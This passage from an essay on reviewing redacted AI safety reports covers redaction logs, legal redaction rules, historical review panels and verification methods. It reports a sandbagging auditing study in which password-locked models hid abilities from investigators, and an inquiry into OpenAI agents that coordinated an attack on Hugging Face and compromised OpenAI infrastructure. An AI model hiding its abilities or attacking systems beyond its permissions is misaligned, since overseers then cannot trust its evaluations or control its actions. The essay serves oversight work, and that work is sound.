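METR concluded that, on balance, publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside. Both judgements can be true, because a passage may contain one sensitive detail and several harmless ones. But METR did not identify this passage either, so readers cannot press Anthropic to release the harmless part. A reviewer who makes such a finding should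 at least give the footnote number, which reveals nothing about the content.

METR said that the hidden text had no large influence on its conclusions, which answers the question of whether the redactions were material. METR counted the same five redactions in its reviews of the February and March versions of the report, so Anthropic's revisions do not seem to have changed how much the company withheld.

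### What California and New York require

Anthropic wrote its own redaction policy for the Opus 4.6 report, but the law now sets minimum requirements for redactions in some safety documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to explain their redactions, keep the full text for five years, and redact only what is "necessary" for a permitted purpose, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety.

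These requirements cover only documents that developers publish to comply with the statute. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Requiring only a summary weakens the redaction rule considerably, because a developer can leave out an inconvenient test without redacting anything and so doesn't have to explain the omission. A fuller risk report that a company publishes voluntarily may fall outside the rule.

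The statute prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives some protection against a slanted summary, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The redaction clause does not mention a redaction's length, location or effect on the conclusions, so a developer could probably comply with a single general note. The clause also gives outside reviewers no right to read the full text. It is useful mainly because it keeps the evidence in existence in case the state's Attorney General, who enforces the statute through civil penalties, asks for it.

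New York will have nearly the same rule as California when its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* now contains the same grounds for redaction and the same duties to explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

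Older descriptions of the New York act can mislead on this last point. The original wording required developers to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years, according to the National Law Review. The new wording does not specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a developer could destroy the full text while people are still using the model. An advisory body that may want to revisit its advice should agree on a longer period with the sponsor before the review starts.

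### A redaction log for an invented report

A redaction log is a table that lists every cut, so that reviewers can see the gaps together and ask about each one. In an invented example, a developer tests a new model on 40 hacking tasks, each set in a purpose-built practice network. The model solves a task if it retrieves a hidden password before time runs out. The developer concludes that the model cannot reliably carry out a serious attack. In the version for reviewers without full access, the developer gives the results for 32 tasks, of which the model solved six, and withholds the other eight tasks and their results as hazardous.

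The paper could have presented this as an evaluation of 32 tasks and renumbered the list. Every figure would have been correct, but no reviewer would have known to ask about the omitted tasks. The log prevents this by showing the original total.

| Place and size | What is missing | Reason | What reviewers get instead | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task list: 8 of 40 entries, about 4 pages | Descriptions of the eight tasks | Hazardous: usable methods of attack | A summary of the general skill that each task tests | Unclear until a reader with full access compares them with the other 32 |
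| Results table: 8 of 40 rows | Whether the model solved each task | Hazardous: could show which methods work | Rows kept and marked "withheld"; secretariat has asked for a combined total | High: the overall score depends on them |
| Annex A: about 60 pages | Transcripts of the eight tasks | Hazardous: usable methods of attack | Nothing; only readers with full access receive the annex | Possibly high: failed attempts may have come close |
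| Methods section: one figure | Cost of each attempt | Trade secret | A range of $50 to $100 | Low according to the authors; nobody else has checked |

The columns follow METR's criteria. The first two record the scope, and the third records the justification. The fourth helps reviewers judge the balance, because a cut is easier to defend when the authors have offered a reasonable substitute. The authors can draft the last column, which covers materiality, but somebody else with full access should confirm each entry, since authors are poor judges of whether their own omissions matter.

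The log lists the task descriptions and the results separately because the case for withholding them differs. A description of an attack may help a criminal carry it out. The number of tasks the model solved is much less useful to a criminal, and it is the figure reviewers need most. If the log had combined them in one entry marked "hazardous", the danger of releasing the descriptions would have seemed to justify withholding the results too.

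The log should also record the date of the version it describes, who holds the full text and how long they must keep it. The date matters because authors often revise a report during a review. METR published separate reviews of the February and March texts of the Opus 4.6 report, and recommended its review of the text it had originally received.

A detailed log can itself be sensitive, so the secretariat may have to restrict it to the reviewers. Other readers should still get a redaction statement, a short note on what kind of material the authors removed, why they removed it and whether it mattered to the conclusions. For the invented report, the statement could be:

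> The authors tested the model on 40 tasks. This version gives the results for 32, of which the model solved six. The authors removed the other eight tasks and their results because they consider them hazardous. The missing results could change the overall conclusion.

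## What reviewers can and cannot judge

The invented hacking report withholds eight results that could change its conclusion. Reviewers who receive the redacted version can still find serious faults, such as a bad argument or a badly designed test. But they cannot tell whether the developer counted its results correctly or ran other tests it never mentioned. A panel should therefore go through the report claim by claim, as METR did with Anthropic's four main claims about Opus 4.6, and ask what a reviewer would have to read or do to test each one.

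### Sorting claims by access

Reviewers can usually find faults in the reasoning or the method by reading a redacted text, but without the underlying files they tend to miss faults in the data or the record. The table gives a possible fault of each kind in the invented report.

| What the reviewer is judging | Possible fault in the hacking test | What it takes to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The authors argue that a model that fails most tasks is harmless, although a criminal may need only one success | Redacted text |
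| Definitions | A task counts as a failure if the model finds the password a minute late | Redacted text |
| Study design | The model works alone, although a criminal could help it when it gets stuck | Redacted text |
| Statistical method | The model tries each task once, and the authors give no margin of error | Redacted text |
| Fit between evidence and conclusion | The tasks use small practice networks, but the conclusion covers attacks on large companies | Redacted text |
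| Accuracy of the data | The results table shows a failure where the model in fact found the password | Transcripts |
| Completeness of the record | The developer ran 45 tasks and listed only 40 | Computer logs that the authors cannot edit |
| Selective reporting | The developer tested three versions of the model and reported only the weakest | Logs of every run, or a test plan written in advance |
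| Quality of execution | A broken tool kept the model from connecting to some of the networks | Transcripts, or a new run of the test |

Reviewers can judge a method only if the authors describe it fully. For example, if the authors cut the time limit used to define success from the methods section, reviewers cannot question that definition, and the cut protects very little. A secretariat that can win only a few arguments about redactions should prioritize those about the methods.

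An objection based on a redacted text is usually safer than an endorsement. One serious flaw is enough to reject an argument, but a reviewer who endorses a conclusion also vouches for the data and the unseen pages. An objection can still be wrong, because the hidden text may answer it. For example, the developer may have run a second experiment in which an expert helped the model, then withheld it as hazardous. So the reviewer should write "the visible tests do not cover a criminal who helps the model", which the authors can rebut by pointing to the experiment, rather than "the developer ignored this risk".

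A panel without access to the data needs to make its endorsement conditional. It can honestly sign "The method could support this conclusion if the authors ran the test as they describe and reported all the results", but not "We confirm the conclusion". OpenAI's outside review of gpt-oss falls between the two. The assessors' advice led the company to change its final retraining procedure, which is a good result for a review of method. However, OpenAI also describes the assessors' job as "confirmation of the claims", which they could not fully provide without retraining the model themselves.

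Outsiders sometimes catch selective reporting, as METR did when it compared two public accounts of Anthropic's staff survey. A reviewer can look for discrepancies between accounts, but finding none proves little, since authors who leave out a result rarely publish it elsewhere.

### How far eight missing results could move the score

With six successes in the 32 visible results and eight results missing, reviewers can still calculate the best and worst cases for all 40 tasks:

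- If the model failed all eight withheld tasks, it solved 6 of 40, or 15%.
- If it solved all eight, it solved 14 of 40, or 35%.

If a model solved *s* of the visible tasks and the developer withheld *m* of the *N* total results, the true success rate must lie between *s*/*N* and (*s* + *m*)/*N*. The gap between these limits is *m*/*N*, so a developer that withholds a fifth of its results leaves an uncertainty of 20 percentage points. For example, if the visible successes make up 15% of all tasks, the true rate lies between 15% and 35%.

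Whether that uncertainty matters depends on the decision. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 40% of the tasks. That would take 16 successes, and the model has at most 14, so the panel can report, without reading further, that the model did not reach the threshold.

With a threshold of 25%, the panel cannot decide whether the model passes. The model would need ten successes, so it must have solved at least four of the withheld tasks. The panel should say that it cannot decide without knowing how many of those tasks the model solved. It should not take the midpoint of 15% and 35% and report 25% as the most likely figure, because the visible results give no reason to favour the middle of the range.

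The sponsor could settle this without describing any of the attacks. If it discloses that the model solved "at most three" of the eight, the overall rate is at most 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, which is below the threshold. Disclosing "no more than half" would not settle it, because half of eight is four, and four would bring the rate to exactly 25%. The secretariat should work out which limit would settle the question before it asks the sponsor for one.

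The visible rate, 6 out of 32 or about 19%, is not enough to show that the rate across all the tasks is below 25%. Using it that way assumes that the model did about as well on the eight withheld tasks as on the others, which would be fair if the authors had picked the eight at random. But they picked them for being dangerous, and how dangerous a task looks may depend on whether the model solved it.

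A transcript in which the model breaks into a network contains a working method of attack, while a transcript of a failed attempt may contain nothing a criminal could use. A developer that withholds the hazardous transcripts will therefore tend to withhold successes, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. The bias can also run the other way if the most dangerous attacks are the most difficult. In that case, the model may have failed nearly all of the withheld tasks, and 19% would be too high. Reviewers who cannot see the results do not know which effect is stronger, so they should report the full range.

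The overall success rate may also be the wrong measure for testing the developer's conclusion that its model cannot reliably carry out a *serious* attack. If the eight withheld tasks are the serious ones, the 32 visible results have little bearing on that conclusion, and the model's success rate on serious attacks could be anything from zero to 100%. A panel could then truthfully report that the model stayed below the 40% threshold and still have no grounds for accepting the developer's conclusion.

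Even the limits of 15% and 35% hold only if the six visible successes are correct and the developer ran 40 tasks, and the panel has to take both on trust. If the developer ran 45 tasks and left five off the list, the model could have solved as many as 19 of 45, or 42%, and the finding about the 40% threshold could be wrong. The panel also can't use the limits to predict how the model would do on new tasks, since a different set of 40 would give a somewhat different score.

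### The 2008 review of a bioterrorism risk assessment

A panel's view of a method can change sharply between its first impression and its final verdict. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk that terrorists would release any of 28 biological agents, according to the National Academies. A committee of the Academies' National Research Council reviewed the method. In its interim report, published early in 2007, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete", as quoted in DHS's (2008) reply to a draft of the final report. In the final report, the committee said that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies.

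The two sides disagreed about what the committee had been able to see. According to DHS, the draft partly explained the harsher verdict by saying the committee received the full 2006 assessment only after it had issued the interim report. DHS replied that its security records showed copies going to the chair, another member and the Academies' headquarters on 16 October 2006, and that the two members had had time to read the assessment at a contractor's site earlier that month. Both accounts could be true if only those two had read it, in which case most of the committee approved the interim report without seeing the assessment it was about. DHS was defending its own work, so its account deserves some caution. A published list of who had read what, and when, would have prevented the argument.

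The committee objected mainly to the logic of the method. DHS used event trees, which engineers developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors and similar systems. An event tree breaks an attack into steps, gives each possible outcome of a step a probability, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. DHS treated terrorists' choices as steps too, and experts supplied their probabilities. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the final report, points out that terrorists choose their methods and targets to do damage and adapt when their opponents do. If the United States stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, for example, a terrorist who hears about it may switch to another, but a probability set in advance stays the same. The committee wanted the analysis to produce the probability of each choice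 instead of taking it as an input.

DHS reasonably replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already taken terrorists' aims and decisions into account, and that the committee's alternatives overestimated terrorists by assuming they know which choices will do the most harm, when even the US government cannot always predict this. According to DHS, one committee member defended its use of the analysts' judgement at a meeting in February 2007, but the draft did not mention his view.

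An outsider can follow that dispute in the published texts and take a side. An outsider can also judge the committee's objection to the smallpox model without secret data. The model traced every possible route of transmission, but so little was known about how smallpox spreads that the committee called the resulting precision "illusory".

A reader who has neither the model nor the data cannot settle the dispute about calculation errors. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) refers to mathematical and statistical mistakes that "corrupted results". DHS replied that only one of the supposed errors was real, that this error had not affected the results, and that DHS had already corrected it for the next edition. It also said that a second, simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its rankings.

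Poor documentation may have made the dispute worse. The committee recommended that DHS describe its models clearly in mathematical terms and list all its data sources, in enough detail for scientific peer review, and judged that the 2006 assessment had not done this. If so, DHS could accuse the committee of misunderstanding the calculations, and the committee could reply that DHS had not documented them properly. Access to a report helps reviewers much less when the report does not explain how its numbers were calculated.

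The committee suggested three other ways to model terrorists' decisions but did not claim that any would be adequate on its own. According to the National Academies, the committee also acknowledged that it did not know how the agencies on DHS's list of users would apply the assessment.

The published chapter still advises against using the assessment, but it is milder on two points than the draft that DHS quoted. The draft said the assessment "does not consider intelligent adversaries", while the chapter says it "does not properly model" them. The new wording is more accurate because the committee could see how DHS had built its model but could not know what the analysts had been thinking. The draft also said that one of the alternatives, which the committee's chair had been promoting at conferences, resolves all the major deficiencies. The chapter says only that it has "the potential" to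 do so, which is more accurate because nobody had yet tried it at full scale.

### The 2011 review of the FBI's anthrax science

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at an Army laboratory, and the Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008 before a trial, so no court tested the science. That year the FBI asked for an independent review, which the National Research Council published in 2011 as *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation*.

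The committee's charge suited a panel that would see only part of the evidence. The committee was to decide whether the FBI's techniques were reliable and whether the FBI had drawn appropriate scientific conclusions from them. It was not to assess how much the science proved in any legal case or offer a view on anyone's guilt.

The FBI gave the committee about 9,000 pages but did not explain in writing why its scientists had run each analysis or how the analysis had contributed to the investigation. The documents often used different codes for the same set of samples, and some were partly redacted. According to the National Research Council, the FBI always responded to questions, but some of its answers were terse, and it deflected some questions as intrusions into the criminal investigation even when the committee explained that they were scientific. The committee spent considerable time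 working out what the documents meant before it could evaluate them.

The committee also had trouble finding out what the FBI had concluded. The investigators had not given it their conclusions in writing, and their presentations differed from what the Department of Justice had told the public. A sponsor can prevent this by giving the panel a numbered list of the claims under review. This committee had to compile its own list, and it published the official conclusions next to its comments. Five of these conclusions show how the committee's verdicts varied.

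| Official conclusion | Committee's verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody had genetically engineered the bacteria | The evidence strongly supported this |
| Nobody had added a substance to make the spores spread more easily | It found no evidence of an additive, but nobody had convincingly explained the silicon measurements from one letter |
| The spores came from the Army flask, known as RMR-1029 | The genetic results were consistent with this but did not prove it |
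| The sender must have had significant technical skill | The science gave no basis for estimating the skill needed, and preparation could have taken two or three days or several months |
| The FBI's samples were a comprehensive representation of the strain | It could not conclude that the FBI had found every laboratory that held the strain |

The verdict on the flask was the most important, and the committee needed no secret information to reach it. The spores in the letters and the spores in the flask shared certain mutations. The FBI took this as evidence of a common origin, but the same mutations could have arisen separately in different cultures, and the investigators had not rigorously explored that possibility. A competent outsider can find this kind of gap in reasoning by comparing a conclusion with the experiments behind it. The last verdict in the table is about whether a record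 was complete, and the committee could only decline to vouch for the FBI's claim.

The committee reviewed no classified material because it had agreed with the FBI that the public would be able to read everything it considered. Leading scientists and agency directors with top secret clearances, who had advised the FBI for years, had used such material. In November 2010, when the report was nearly finished, officials told the committee of further information that it could assess only by reading classified files. The FBI supplied another 641 unclassified pages in December and gave a last briefing in January.

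The committee first learned from this late material about samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests had found inconsistent signs of the strain's DNA, but nobody had managed to grow the bacterium from the samples. The finding might have been a laboratory error or might have mattered a great deal, and the committee did not guess which. It declined to review the classified files, partly because of the delay and partly because of its agreement with the FBI, and recommended that somebody else do so.

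The drawback of that decision was that the committee published its report without resolving the overseas evidence. But readers could obtain the FBI documents the committee had used, because the Academies released them with the report, and they knew which evidence no independent reviewer had yet examined. The committee also limited its central finding, saying that nobody could reach a definitive conclusion about the origin of the spores "based on the available scientific evidence alone". It did not say whether the Department of Justice had accused the right man.

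### How many faults reviewers find

Reviewers do not always notice faults in the material they can see. The best evidence comes from medical journals, where referees normally read the whole paper. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers. They recruited 607 *BMJ* reviewers and randomly assigned them to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training. The reviewers received the papers one at a time, the first before any training. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article about the failings of peer review.

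On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and found that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

The reviewers who recommended rejection had found more of the errors. For instance, over 60% of them noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Some reviews were therefore more favorable because the reviewer had missed errors. A sponsor should not treat a review that raises no objections as strong evidence that the work is sound.

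Adding reviewers helps catch more errors. If every error were equally easy to find and three reviewers worked independently, each with the 29% success rate from the first paper, together they would find about 64% of the errors. In practice they would find fewer, because some errors are so hard to notice that nearly everyone misses them. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Outside specialists may be particularly useful with these errors, since they may know earlier work that the authors overlooked.

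A government panel or paid evaluator may well do better than the average journal referee, because it can spend far longer on a report and can question the authors. But the errors in the *BMJ* trial were methodological, the kind a reviewer is supposed to be able to judge from the text, and redaction would have made them harder to find.

Deception by an AI model is harder still to detect, even with much better access. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested whether experts could recognise models that deliberately underperform (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). They based the test on an earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams with different levels of access searched for a model's hidden objective.

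One team trained five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers prove that the models had the abilities they seemed to lack. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd behaviours that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models had hidden abilities, and on which tests. To win, it had to assign a probability of dishonesty of at least 90% to each dishonest model and no more than 50% to each honest one.

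| Stage | What the investigators could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read transcripts, try new prompts and examine the models' internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Also train the models further | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

At the first stage, the investigators missed one of the dishonest models and accused all three honest ones. Random guessing would have been more accurate on average. Being able to train the models helped them catch the one they had missed, but they still got three of the five wrong.

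The researchers' most successful technique was to train a model on correct answers to the test questions. A single example restored the full performance of a model that had been hiding its ability. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters little for most reviews, because the sponsor needs to know what the model can do more than whether it was hiding the ability. A panel without access to the model can still ask the authors whether they tried this kind of training and how it changed the score.

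The experiment was small, and Taylor and colleagues say it cannot support statistical guarantees. The same investigators took part in both stages, so some of their improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the extra access. The artificial models may also have been unusual. A model that developed the habit on its own might show it in its written reasoning, or might not respond to the training that worked here.

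Even so, these investigators had far more access than most advisory bodies get. A panel that works from a redacted report cannot read all the transcripts or retrain the model, and it cannot rule out deliberate underperformance. If the hacking report says that the model "cannot" do something, the panel should ask for it to say that the model "did not" do it in these tests.

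## Making up for what reviewers cannot see

A panel that has read the redacted hacking report still doesn't know how the model did on the eight withheld tasks, or whether the developer ran tasks it never listed. It may be able to find out without full access by questioning the developer, sending one trusted reader to look at the transcripts, or having somebody run a program over them and return a count. With these methods, a panel can answer only narrower questions than it could with the full record. The easiest methods also depend most on the sponsor's honesty, so a panel should start with them and use stronger checks where its conclusion depends on the answer.

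### Written questions

A written answer proves only that the sponsor was willing to put a statement on record. It is still worth requesting, because a false statement can embarrass the sponsor later and asking takes almost no effort.

How much the panel learns depends on how it words its questions. A developer that considers its unreported runs irrelevant can answer yes to "Did you report all the relevant results?" A better question is "How many times did you start the hacking test, including runs you stopped early, and which of those runs are missing from the report?", because the answer is a number that someone with the computer logs can check. The panel should also ask how the developer chose the records it supplied and who looked up each answer.

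METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relied partly on companies' answers. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about what those models could do and how the company used and monitored them. METR could test claims about a model's abilities by running the model. It is harder to check from outside how closely a company monitors its systems, though METR also drew on an exercise in which embedded testers played the attacker.

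### Interviews with staff

An interview lets the reviewer ask follow-up questions and hear about problems that nobody thought to put on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots". Interviews also take up the sponsor's staff time, and somebody may let a secret slip.

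Interviews can mislead a panel when the sponsor chooses who is interviewed, even if nobody is coached. The sponsor can offer the person who wrote the report and not the engineer who watched half the test runs crash. A panel should therefore ask for people by what they did ("whoever restarted the failed runs"), talk to at least two of them separately, and record whom it asked for but did not get. It should also record whether a manager was in the room, because most employees will be more careful in front of one.

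An employee's memory is also weaker evidence than a log. If an interviewee says the team discarded five runs because of a network fault, the panel knows which five runs to ask about, but not yet whether the network was at fault.

### A secure reading room

In a secure reading room, approved reviewers read restricted documents under supervision and take no copies away. The EU set up an electronic version for its scientific panel. A reading room lets reviewers establish what a document contains, including the text on either side of a redaction.

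The main danger is that reviewers will rush. The annex to the invented report has 60 pages of transcripts, so a reviewer with a two-hour slot has two minutes a page. Reviewers also can't take a table home to recheck the sums. They should decide beforehand which claims to check, ask for a computer with a search function and a spreadsheet, and write down their findings before they leave. The secretariat should keep a signed record of who read which document and when.

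Reviewers cannot tell from the contents of a reading room what the sponsor left out. A reviewer who has read everything there may feel fully informed, but that feeling is not evidence that the material is complete.

### A check by a cleared third party

If no panel member can see the material, the sponsor can give access to someone both sides trust. Britain did this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where security-cleared engineers examined the source code of products used in British networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, so in 2014 the government set up an oversight board to judge the centre's work. A senior cyber security official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and Huawei, government departments and network operators had seats on it. Each year the board had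 security-cleared auditors from the accountancy firm Ernst & Young check whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

An outsider who read the board's annual report was thus relying on engineers who had read the code, auditors who had examined the engineers' independence, and a board that drew the conclusion. The auditors did not assess the code, so their result could differ from the board's. In 2018 the auditors had no major concerns about the centre's independence, yet in that year's annual report the board gave "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. The board had been satisfied in earlier years, and its conclusion changed partly because the centre could not confirm that the source code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for converting source code into the software that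 a machine runs was too inconsistent for the engineers to reproduce the result reliably.

The Huawei board's phrase "limited assurance" can mislead, because accountants use it for an engagement with fewer checks than a full audit. The board meant something worse, since it said that its arrangements had worked properly and had exposed causes for concern. A panel that borrows the phrase should say whether it did fewer checks than it wanted to or checked thoroughly and found problems.

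A third party can also repeat a calculation. In France, the certification service cascad does this for researchers whose results rest on confidential data, such as tax or company records, that a journal's referees cannot obtain. Pérignon and colleagues described the arrangement in *Science* in 2019. A cascad reviewer who has permission to use the data logs in remotely to a secure data centre, which the data never leave, and works on a copy of the author's computing environment. The reviewer runs the author's code on the original data, compares the output with the paper's tables and figures, and issues a certificate recording how well they match.

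A certificate rules out some common failures, such as a table copied from an old version of the analysis or code that no longer runs. It doesn't show that the data are accurate or that the author chose a sensible method, and rerunning faulty code reproduces its mistakes. For the invented hacking report, a check like cascad's could confirm that the results file contains 40 rows and gives the success rate the developer reported. It would not reveal that the developer had deleted five rows before handing the file over.

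### A random sample drawn by the reviewer

The full record may be too long for anybody to read. Suppose a developer says that it correctly scored 10,000 transcripts of its model at work. A reviewer draws 60 of them at random, has a cleared reader check each one, and finds no fault. If a share *p* of all the transcripts is faulty, the chance that 60 random draws miss every faulty one is (1 − *p*)^60. The reviewer sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

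(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95% upper limit on the share of faulty transcripts is therefore about 5%. If the true share were higher, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of records drawn gives the approximate limit, so a reviewer who wants a limit of 1% needs about 300 clean records.

Five percent of 10,000 is 500, so the full set could contain hundreds of scoring errors even if the sample contains none. Sampling is a good check on routine scoring, but it is a poor way to find a disaster that may have happened only once. If a single transcript among the 10,000 shows the model attacking a real company, a sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it.

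The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every fault. The *BMJ* reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in their first test paper. If a reader who did no better with transcripts found no faults in 60 of them, the upper limit on the share of faulty transcripts would be about 17%.

There is no such limit if the sponsor chose the records. A developer with 9,940 faulty transcripts and 60 good ones could hand over the 60 good ones, and the reviewer would learn only that 60 good transcripts exist. The formula also doesn't apply if the sponsor chose honestly, for instance by sending whatever was easiest to retrieve, because those records may differ from the rest.

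The order of steps therefore matters:

1. The sponsor fixes a numbered list of all the records. The list can leave out their contents.
2. The reviewer compares the total with a count from another source, such as the bills for computing time.
3. The reviewer draws the numbers, after the sponsor can no longer change the list.
4. The sponsor produces every record drawn. The reviewer counts any that it refuses to produce as faulty.

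The last rule stops a sponsor from withholding awkward items. One refusal among 60 draws raises the upper limit from about 5% to 7.7%. Reviewers are most likely to skip the second step, and without it the sample covers only what the sponsor chose to list.

### Code run on data the reviewer never sees

A reviewer can also write a program, have the sponsor run it on restricted data and receive only the result. METR wants investigators of AI incidents to be able to do this with training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The program would be a set of instructions for an AI model to sort records, and investigators could use it to estimate how often similar misbehaviour had occurred during training.

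Having the sponsor run a program that counts records containing a fault covers far more material than a human could read, and the reviewer learns few secrets. But the count is right only if the sponsor ran the program unchanged on the complete data and the program detected the fault reliably. If it missed every case phrased in an unexpected way, a reviewer who never sees the records will not notice. One remedy is to add invented records that contain the fault and see whether the count rises by the right number. A reader with clearance can also check a random sample of the records the program did not flag.

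To stop the sponsor from changing the program, the parties can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. In 2024 OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, tried this approach in biosecurity with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the partners used GPT-2, an old and weak model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of a confidential benchmark. The computation took just over a minute. It showed that a model could be run on a set of questions without either owner seeing the other's property, but because of the substitutions it could not show whether any current model was dangerous.

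In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) applied the method to a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It used general safety questions rather than a biosecurity benchmark, drawn from the unused questions of a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. Google would not hand over the model's weights, and the test would have lost value if Google had seen the questions. Both sides first approved the code. The hardware then issued a signed statement of what code was running, and the encrypted questions and weights entered the enclave. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

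Some of the code was itself secret, so the designers let each side approve code it could not fully read, after software had confirmed that the hidden parts could perform only permitted operations and could not reach the network. The evaluator would at least know what the hidden code could not do, whereas a reviewer usually cannot tell how a redacted page might affect the argument.

The trial fell short of that design. Adapting the whole model was too large a job, so AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would not be inspected. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that they got the same result, a problem similar to the one the engineers in Banbury had with Huawei's software. Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's statement, so AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the proof. According to MINT Research, encryption added less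 than 5% to the computing needed, while the legal agreements and code review took most of the effort.

A panel that receives such a result should ask whether the model in the enclave is the one customers use, and who will see the score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public learned how the test worked but not Gemini's results.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Reviewers who work on site can combine several of these substitutes by reading records, questioning staff and running their own analyses in the same week. They can also discover that their evidence has been incomplete, as happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents'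 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the visit grew.

| Time at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | The planned visit of two days. The researchers' first report to OpenAI raised questions about how it had put the datasets together |
| 5 and 6 August | OpenAI clarified those questions, and the researchers ran more experiments. Their second report noted that the data were incomplete |
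| 15 and 16 August | OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts |

The two planned days had become six, and the researchers received the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit. They got it because they had asked where the data came from, as well as what it showed, and had then described the gaps in writing. OpenAI also deserves credit for inviting them back twice, which the original plan did not require.

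The extra visits let the researchers correct at least one misreading. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and they first took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July, they might have published the mistake.

By the end, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents used to communicate, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. They could not say, for example, why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July.

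The three people on the inquiry could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, later wrote that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The inquiry's figures may therefore be affected by the agents' errors as well as by the missing records.

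In one place, the researchers drew a random sample of 30 agents' runs and found that nine (30%) had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. With a sample this small, the 95% range runs from about 15% to 49%. That range applies only to the collection they sampled, so the fuller set of transcripts made the figure more useful in a way that a larger sample from the old set could not have.

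OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. According to MINT Research, the agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers could therefore establish much about what the agents had done, but far less about why OpenAI had ended up with models inclined to do it. METR says that to find out why, investigators would need to run all the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts and interview staff. According to The Decoder, METR would also like developers to test whether removing parts of the training data changes the behaviour.

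Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for answering their questions and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts at a busy time. But a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms of access extremely restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI was generous for a company that could have refused, but an air crash investigator's access doesn't depend on whether the airline is willing to give it.

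### OpenAI's embedded assessments

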